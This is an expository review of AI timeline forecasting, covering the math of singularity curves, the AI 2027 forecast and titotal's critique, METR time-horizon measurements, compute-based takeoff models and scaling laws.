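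Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely, because training a large system or building a better chip will always take some minimum time. If no step in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, growth would accelerate for about four years and then become exponential, with computers still getting 4,096 times faster every year. Ord says that ruling out a singularity does not make self-improving AI safe or its pace manageable.

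His theorem also concerns what happens at infinity, but forecasters usually want to know when AI will pass some finite threshold. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can pass that threshold in the same month as one that always stays finite. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which equations cannot hold for long than for correcting a particular date.

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the functional form, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. If some measure of ability, A, grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and its growth rate went on rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never become infinite, although many people would take the first three months for the start of a singularity.

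### The curve in AI 2027

A forecast that reached a very large audience depended on a choice of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), from the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the paper's results table, the simpler of its two methods gave a median of 2027 in April 2025.

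That method extends the trend in time horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that an AI system succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person that long, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, set the target at a month and a half of work, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years. They gave most of the probability to two growth curves. In the exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the superexponential curve, which received about 45 per cent of the probability, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

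Call the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α. The time needed for n doublings is

$$T_0 + T_0(1-\alpha) + \dots + T_0(1-\alpha)^{n-1} = T_0 \, \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As n increases, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀/α. With the forecast's central values this is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, or January 2029 if the count begins in April 2025. By then the horizon has doubled infinitely many times. Written as a smooth curve, it is

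$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

with t in months. This is the growth equation once more, with the time horizon in place of A and r at about 1.15.

Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in T₀/α. In June 2025 the blogger and computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that an AI system could therefore start with a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still reach the target within T₀/α. The table below gives more moderate cases, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

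| Starting horizon | Target | Months needed, steady doubling | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 206 | 44.6 |

Making the starting system 60 billion times worse delays the superexponential forecast by 15 months. A Reddit user tested this change in the team's code, which also draws its inputs at random and lets AI speed up research. With a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

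The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agree that the end date depends only on T₀ and α, but they argue that the first doubling time should not stay fixed when the starting horizon is lowered. They think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a much weaker system should also start with much slower doublings, which shifts the whole curve to the right. By this rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the singularity would be about 163 years away.

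This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity. In terms of the growth equation, the Reddit user held the doubling time fixed, while the forecasters would hold k fixed, which is the more natural choice. But the answer gives no evidence for the value of α, and the end date depends heavily on it. An α of 5 per cent puts the singularity 90 months away, and 15 per cent puts it 30 months away. The April version fixed α at 10 per cent in every run, and an update the following month treated it as uncertain.

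### Reasons for expecting a superexponential

The forecasters now rest their case for faster-than-exponential growth mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks mostly require the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while success at very short tasks depends on many separate pieces of knowledge. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less additional progress than going from one minute to two.

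titotal rejects the idea that horizons should shoot to infinity, on the ground that a person given an enormous length of time could accomplish a great deal. Ord's paper helps the forecasters here, though only up to a point. He compares the time horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs between failures. That measure becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 per cent, and there is nothing paradoxical about a machine that doesn't fail. By the same reasoning, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

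Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, this barely constrains its path between 15 minutes and a month and a half. The forecasters concede that growth could conceivably stay close to exponential until shortly before that point. Lifland also estimated how difficult successive doublings would be, and only then checked what his estimates implied for the curve. They suggested that the chosen form speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He looked for a better function, found none as simple, and kept the original for the successor model with a central α of 8 per cent.

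### The same endpoints, a different path

The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research as it improves, a less visible choice of form that changed the forecast by most of a year. Even its "exponential" option therefore grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. titotal objected to that label, and the forecasters have since qualified it.

In Lifland's version, AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once there was a superhuman coder. The program had to fill in the values between. Halfway along, it used the geometric mean of the two multipliers:

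$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Lifland had meant to apply the mean to the *extra* speed that AI provides, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end:

$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

Both rules start at 1.1 and finish at 8.5, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the error. titotal found it with a *backcast*, which runs the model backwards to compare it with the past. For 2022 the backcast gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. The *Response* accepts that this was a bug and says that fixing it alone moves the median date nine months later. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

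The correction made the superexponential backcast, which had looked poor, look much better, while the exponential one missed the earliest three points by more than before. The forecasters attribute much of the good fit to luck, because they hadn't checked the curves against past data before publishing.

titotal found too that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model at all. Its caption said that each doubling got 15 per cent easier, although the model used 10. The forecasters apologised, and later discovered that the graph's code had applied the 15 per cent to doublings of the *logarithm* of the horizon. They argue that the mistake understated their case, since the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, and new AI systems would have looked even more impressive beside the real one. That may be so, but people were comparing new results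 with a curve that nobody had forecast.

### Six curves through one set of points

METR's record had only eleven data points when titotal wrote. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the AI 2027 form with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38 per cent. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also speeds up over time. The two curves fitted the record almost equally well, and both fitted it better than the curves in the forecast did. By 2030 the first curve gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months.

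titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that explains why some of the data deserve more weight than the rest. The dates show when each curve reaches the two forecasters' targets.

| Story | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest points don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
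| The faster growth of 2024–2025 is a new, steady exponential | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually ("quadexp") | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Recent gains run out and progress levels off | never | never |

titotal endorses none of them and does not regard them as equally likely. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and wrote that it "would have been very at home on our own blog". Both sides therefore accept that the record leaves the functional form open. They disagree over how far conceptual arguments can fill the gap, and titotal thinks that the ones for this particular curve cannot justify giving it so much of the probability.

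### What METR measured next

Soon after the forecast came out, members of the AI 2027 team said the time horizons of new OpenAI systems were consistent with it, though one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, added that it was far too early to tell. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which had an 80 per cent time horizon of 26 minutes. If we set aside the research speed-up and count from April, the superexponential and exponential curves both give 28.6 minutes for that date. The GPT-5 result was close to this, but it was not evidence for one curve over the other.

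It did not settle the doubling time either. The forecasters calculate about 7 months if they count from February 2025, when the system that had scored 15 minutes was released, and about 4 months if they count from their own publication on 1 April. (By the dates they give, the second figure should be a little over 5.) They say the apparent recent acceleration is not strong evidence for a superexponential.

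METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks than earlier estimates, puts the doubling time at 50 per cent success over the whole record at about 196 days, almost unchanged. Recent growth looks faster. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts it at roughly tenfold a year since 2024, against 3.3-fold on the old trend, but forecasts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027 because developers can't keep raising the share of computing power they spend on one kind of training. The same acceleration could therefore be the start of a superexponential, a new steady exponential or a temporary burst.

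Early in 2026 METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, so the estimate was well ahead of schedule. The post advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. The estimate was still far below the ten-year tasks that the two fastest of titotal's curves reach in 2026.

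The measurements become less reliable just where the curves begin to separate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, and Ord notes that METR does not use its current set to estimate horizons beyond 16 hours. The AI 2027 superexponential reaches 16 hours after 21 months, and so does an ordinary exponential that doubles every 3.5 months instead of every 4.5. Two years later, the exponential has reached about a year of work, while the superexponential has already passed its singularity.

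## How measured and guessed inputs move AI timeline models

METR's record cannot yet show which curve AI progress is following, so forecasters have built larger models that also use other evidence, such as spending on chips and the number of researchers. These models need more inputs, and people have measured only some of them.

Four of these models appeared between 2020 and 2025, each borrowing from earlier work. They all track *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computing power, the same hardware provides twice the effective compute.

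### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a network comparable to the human brain, and when effective compute would reach that amount. The median estimate was 2050, according to the survey of earlier forecasting models in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

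A bare version of the calculation has three inputs. If training requires R operations, the largest training run today has an effective compute of C, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln(R/C)}{\ln g}$$

Forecasters can estimate C and g from records of past training runs, chip prices and software. R is largely a guess, because nobody knows how an artificial network compares with a brain. A later model used 10³⁶ operations as its central value for R, in line with Cotra's report, at a time when large training runs used about 10²⁴. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, closing that gap takes 24 years.

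In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of that later model, the reviewer would not be surprised if artificial networks could do what the brain does with 1 per cent of its cortical synapses. If that is right, and a smaller network also needs proportionately less data, R falls by a factor of 10,000 and the wait falls from 24 years to 16.

The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts of this type have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, a prediction that looks much better now than it did then. But Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040.

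### Davidson's full takeoff model

Cotra's calculation left out how AI helps its own development. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added this in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His model divides human work into many tasks, and AI takes over each one when effective compute reaches the level it requires. The automated labour speeds up research on chips and software, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks. The model calculates this speed-up with an equation of the kind Jones introduced. It also assumes that investors notice and spend much more once AI can do 6 per cent of cognitive work. Davidson's central forecast was that AI would be able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by 2040.

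Some of the inputs come from past trends in hardware, software and spending, but the two that matter most are guesses. One is the requirement of 10³⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), which comes from Cotra's method. The other is the *FLOP gap*, the ratio of the training needed to automate all cognitive work to the training needed to automate 20 per cent of it. Davidson set it at 10,000.

The reviewer thinks the FLOP gap is probably the model's most important input, and doubts the evidence for it. Some of that evidence concerned how much more compute takes a program from weak to strong play in a single game, such as Go. But the FLOP gap is meant to cover the range from the easiest to the hardest useful tasks, and AI had passed the whole human range in some fields before it had begun on others. Davidson also averaged several figures that the reviewer thinks are only lower bounds. If one line of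 evidence shows that the gap is at least 100 and another that it is at least 10,000, then it is at least 10,000, and averaging the two gives too low a figure.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website, built by the research group that programmed Davidson's model, where anyone who disagrees with his numbers can enter their own. The site also reports a *Monte Carlo* analysis, which runs the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges of plausible values, and what Epoch AI calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The reviewer objects that the sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and leaves the others at their default values, which can misrepresent how much an input matters if it interacts with another.

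Some assumptions are out of the visitor's reach. The model has to know how much training AI needs to automate 5 or 10 per cent of work, and its code works this out from the requirement R and the gap G:

$$R_{20\%} = \frac{R}{G} \qquad\qquad R_{5\%} = \frac{R}{G^{9.5/7}}$$

With Davidson's values, automating 20 per cent of work takes 10³² operations and automating 5 per cent takes about 10³⁰·⁶. Suppose a visitor decides the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training than Davidson thought, but sees no reason to change the figure for 20 per cent. The visitor has to enter 10³⁹ for R and 10⁷ for G. This also lowers the figure for 5 per cent to 10²⁹·⁵, about a twelfth of what it was, so investors in the model wake up about two and a half years sooner. The forecast changes in this way even if the visitor doesn't believe that the easiest tasks need less training.

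One of Davidson's main findings is that, if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation *earlier*, because AI starts helping with research sooner. This follows from the equations, but it would hold in the world only if the causes of a slow takeoff did not also delay progress in other ways. For example, difficulty fitting AI into real workplaces could widen the gap and also reduce the money and research that early automation brings in.

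The reviewer also questions Davidson's choice to multiply hardware and software, which assumes that a better method gives the same proportional gain at any scale. In one comparison of two network designs, however, the newer design's advantage grew with the amount of compute. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ operations, multiplying would understate the improvement by a factor of about 150. Three such improvements would make the error a factor of several million, or 13 years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold every two years. Extending a measured pattern over twelve powers of ten is also a bold assumption, but the calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice to multiply.

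Even so, the reviewer thought the report was close to the best anyone could do with the method. He or she compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or computing, and recommended starting the model in 2012 to see how well it reproduced the following decade. The reviewer also suspected that a new trick for getting language models to reason might be enough to produce the forecast AI within a few years, a possibility the equations could not represent.

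Cotra's and Davidson's dates now look late. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and software both improved faster than Davidson's inputs assumed, and Davidson's model with updated figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. New measurements moved the forecast about a decade earlier without any change to the equations. Forecasting models are useful for this kind of update, but it did not change the guesses about the brain and the FLOP gap.

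### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's own model, GATE (2025), keeps the brain-based training requirement and the automation of research, and represents the economy in more detail. AI earns money by automating work, and companies invest some of that money in factories that make more chips. With its median inputs, the model gives human-level AI in 2034. Economists can measure investment and chip production, but the training requirement is still a guess. That guess has a large effect on the result because it determines when automation starts to fund further investment and chip production.

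Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE's technical report in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, spending about three hours on it and skimming some parts. He thought GATE handled the cycle of revenue and investment better than earlier models but made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in takeoff, such as how much better AI systems become at research as their training grows. In his view, these assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people.

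When Greenblatt tried the website, the scenario at the 95th percentile was much less aggressive than his own median. He suspected that no choice of inputs would reproduce his view. If he is right, the model's percentiles can mislead, because they show how much the answer varies with the inputs, assuming the equations are correct. The range may exclude a future that someone who rejects the equations considers likely.

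The AI Futures Project points out that neither Davidson nor GATE's builders claim to have a good model of the period after AI takes over AI research. That limit is reasonable, but it makes GATE more useful for estimating when automation will arrive than for predicting what happens afterward.

### The AI Futures Model

AI 2027 replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new model sets the training requirement by extending the trend in METR's time horizons instead of comparing AI with the brain, and it divides the future into three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, an AI system that can do all of an AI company's coding. The second ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence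 or its progress stalls.

The measured inputs are METR's measurements and the records of past compute and staffing. The authors have to guess how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, how quickly research taste improves and how fast the supply of chips will grow. They acknowledge that only some of the values are based on data and call the rest "intuitive guesses".

The shape of the time-horizon trend is one of the choices that affect the forecast most. With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, a superexponential trend gives an automated coder in 2029, and an exponential trend gives one in 2034. If horizons grow exponentially but double every four months, as they had recently been doing, the date is 2030. Using that faster rate means giving the last two years of data more weight than earlier data.

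After the automated coder, the main question is whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median inputs, it doesn't. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of runs, however, the doublings get shorter. Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge in the following year, and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of the inputs.

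The forecasters defend the exercise as a way to lay out their reasoning for others to examine. Visitors to a website can change the model's inputs, as with Davidson's model, and can also choose a slower curve for time horizons. The forecasters then publish separate "all-things-considered" forecasts. Eli Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave, but he mostly went with the model.

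These are good answers to the charge of hidden assumptions. Readers can see that a year and a half of Lifland's forecast comes from his judgement, not the program. But people can adjust only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. The AI 2027 model treated software progress as if it never became harder, and its developers write that they didn't realise they were assuming this.

### A ledger of revisions

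The December 2025 post explains why the two models' forecasts differ. With median inputs and a superexponential trend, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the delay arose because AI has a smaller effect on research before that milestone in the new model, partly because the authors added diminishing returns and partly because of the bug titotal found. Including the compute that experiments use added another year, as did projecting slower growth in compute and staffing. Changes to other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. The authors say that improvements in modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

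The project has published a breakdown in years only for that revision. The other entries below follow the reasons that its authors list.

| Date | Milestone and median | New data | Changed equations | Changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: 2027–2028 (model), 2030 (Lifland) | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder: December 2031 (model). Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | About 0.6 of the 5 years' delay | About 3 years | About 1.4 years, mostly projections of compute and staffing |
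| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Much: METR's new task set and three new AI systems | None listed | Much: shorter doubling times, and a lower target from Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Some: coding surveys and revenue | Much: two new ways to set the date, and slower training steps | Some: weights for each method |
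| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors) | Most: METR's study of Anthropic | Little: the old model, filtered, beside simpler trends | Some: how to read METR's estimate |

The dates do not form a single series because they refer to different milestones. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an automated coder, and a superhuman AI researcher comes later than an automated coder. In August Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, and by November he thought the harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027, so his view had moved by more than the difference between the two dates. Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Before then, the project had not made clear whether they were.

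Data and judgement are hard to separate in the April 2026 row. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement showed that one year was enough, but at a steady doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

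### Coding speed and revenue as new anchors

The August revision tried to escape that guess about time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simple version of the method, the extra speed above 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift today is U₀, an automated coder corresponds to U*, and the extra speed doubles every D months, the wait is

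$$T = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. With August 2026 as the starting date, the formula shows which guess matters most.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
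| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target, which was the weak point of the time-horizon method, now matters much less. The present uplift matters a great deal, but estimates of it differ widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4 in an April 2026 survey.

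The doubling time also relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The authors acknowledge that employees may exaggerate, but argue that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. That is correct if people overstate the extra speed by a constant factor. But the surveys also differed in that the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

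The other new anchor was revenue. The forecasters fit a curve that links the leading AI company's revenue to the ability of its AI systems, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Accountants can measure revenue well, but its growth rate depends on which companies we count. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration happened because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

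Time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would give, because all three methods use the same larger model and the same people chose the uncertain values. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that those people may have leaned unconsciously towards the dates they already expected, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before he set his inputs for it.

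### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the forecast much more. It estimated how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing.

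They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI systems' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' AI systems gave 1.4.

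METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned these figures into a single input: AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The arithmetic is easy to follow. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of an extra 0.9, then

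$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

With METR's figure for all companies, 1.4, the result is 1.3. If AI accounts for only half of the extra 0.9, the result is 1.45. So the input that contributed most to moving the forecast to 2027 is a measurement multiplied by a guess, and either could be far from the true value.

Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's from August, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. The forecasters kept the model and selected the runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Requiring the runs also to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because it rules out many of those in which the speed-up was growing fastest. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

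Selecting runs is a sound way to learn from data if the equations are right and only the inputs are uncertain. But if the forecast missed because an equation was wrong, the surviving runs may have reached 1.7 only because unusual inputs made up for the error, and those inputs then affect the rest of each run. The authors looked for the cause of the miss but could not reach a strong conclusion. They published five days after METR did because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledged that the modelling might contain mistakes.

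Their conclusion also depends on the acceleration continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also finds it significant that METR saw no obvious obstacle over the next year. But Anthropic's redactions included details about bottlenecks, and METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

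### Forecasts that become inputs

Forecasts that rest on guesses can become inputs to later work. Davidson's model uses Cotra's training requirement, and the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) in turn uses figures from the AI Futures Project to study how long an agreement between two countries to pause AI development could last.

In Gan's model, both countries stop training stronger AI systems but keep adding chips. A country that cheats late in the pause therefore needs less time to gain an advantage than one that cheats at the start, which leaves its rival less time to respond. This response time shrinks from 12 months to 5.7 over the first two years. Once it falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months.

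The AI Futures Project supplied the 18-month takeoff, measured from the automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. It also supplied the follower's six-month lag and the 12 months the follower needs to catch up with a leader that stops. Gan labels these as judgements from a worked example, not estimates. The project's own forecasts of the takeoff's length cover a wide range. Their medians are between 9 and 18 months, but all of them give at least a one-in-ten chance that the takeoff lasts more than 3.6 years, and one gives a one-in-ten chance of more than 15.5 years.

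Gan reran the model with a 36-month takeoff, and the key date moved only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. The borrowed takeoff length hardly affects that date, partly because the rerun kept the 12-month catch-up time, which sets the window and comes from the same source. The takeoff length affects other results more. After a 36-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 per cent in the original version and 10.3 per cent in the slower one. The cost of monitoring has a larger effect still. Halving it keeps cooperation going until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents cooperation from the start.

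Gan presents the result as a test for Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese pause that the AI Futures Project also wrote. If the project has misjudged how far a rival lags, the same mistake may affect both the plan and its test.

### A simulation built by a sceptic

Assumptions matter just as much in simulations that make a fast takeoff look difficult. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would work, a researcher with intelligence β₁ makes progress faster than one with β₀ by a factor of

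$$M = \frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)\,r}{\beta_0 + (1-\beta_0)\,r}$$

Luuk gives an ordinary researcher an intelligence level (β) of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. The speed-up, M, is 1 if every hypothesis works, because intelligence then makes no difference, and 4.8 if one in ten works. As the share of hypotheses that work (r) approaches zero, M approaches its limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the simulations, this comparison gave speed-ups between 1.8 and 8.9. Luuk concludes that the ratio of the two intelligence levels caps the speed-up "regardless of task difficulty".

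The cap follows from the formula, but nobody has measured either level. If the ordinary researcher has a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the cap rises from 9 to 90. The formula also uses the same β for a researcher on easy and hard tasks. A weak chess player may often find the best move in a simple position but almost never in a difficult one, while a grandmaster finds it in both. If research is like that, the cap is higher for harder tasks.

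Luuk also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever runs it. In the physical scenarios each test takes 100 times as long as in the digital ones, and even a perfect researcher needs about 95 times as long to finish. That result follows mostly from the assumption, which leaves out a researcher who thinks of a quicker experiment or learns the answer by reasoning from existing data.

The simulation does support the narrower point that a large advantage over people doesn't guarantee quick results. When Luuk made three quarters of the hypotheses useless, the superintelligent researcher's advantage rose from 1.8-fold to 7.5-fold because the ordinary researcher became much slower. The superintelligent researcher itself took 13 steps instead of 12. Someone who predicts a takeoff within days therefore has to explain how the necessary experiments could finish in time.

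Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems, and accepts that progress may be fast where testing happens on computers. Much AI research is tested this way, including the work at Anthropic that METR examined.

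## Predicting ability from size, data and compute

Forecasting models rely on a link between compute and ability, and the evidence for that link comes from experiments on single AI systems. Builders have become good at predicting how well a new system will guess the next word of a text. But we care about guessing words mostly as a sign of other abilities. Test scores are harder to predict than next-word guessing, and performance on useful work is harder to predict than test scores.

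### From design parameters to loss

A language system first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this. If the system gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers report the average loss over text the system has not seen. They also use *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, which means the system is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

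In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as networks, data and compute grow, over many powers of ten. Researchers call such a relation a *scaling law*. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used form in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The next term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the last is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six operations per parameter per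 token, so N and D determine the compute and it needs no separate term.

Hoffmann's team used its results to design a system called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each one, or 1.4 trillion in all. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated, the formula gives

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}}$$

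$$L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 \approx 1.974$$

That is a perplexity of about 7.2. The two penalties are nearly equal, so doubling either the network's size or the data would reduce the loss by about 0.017.

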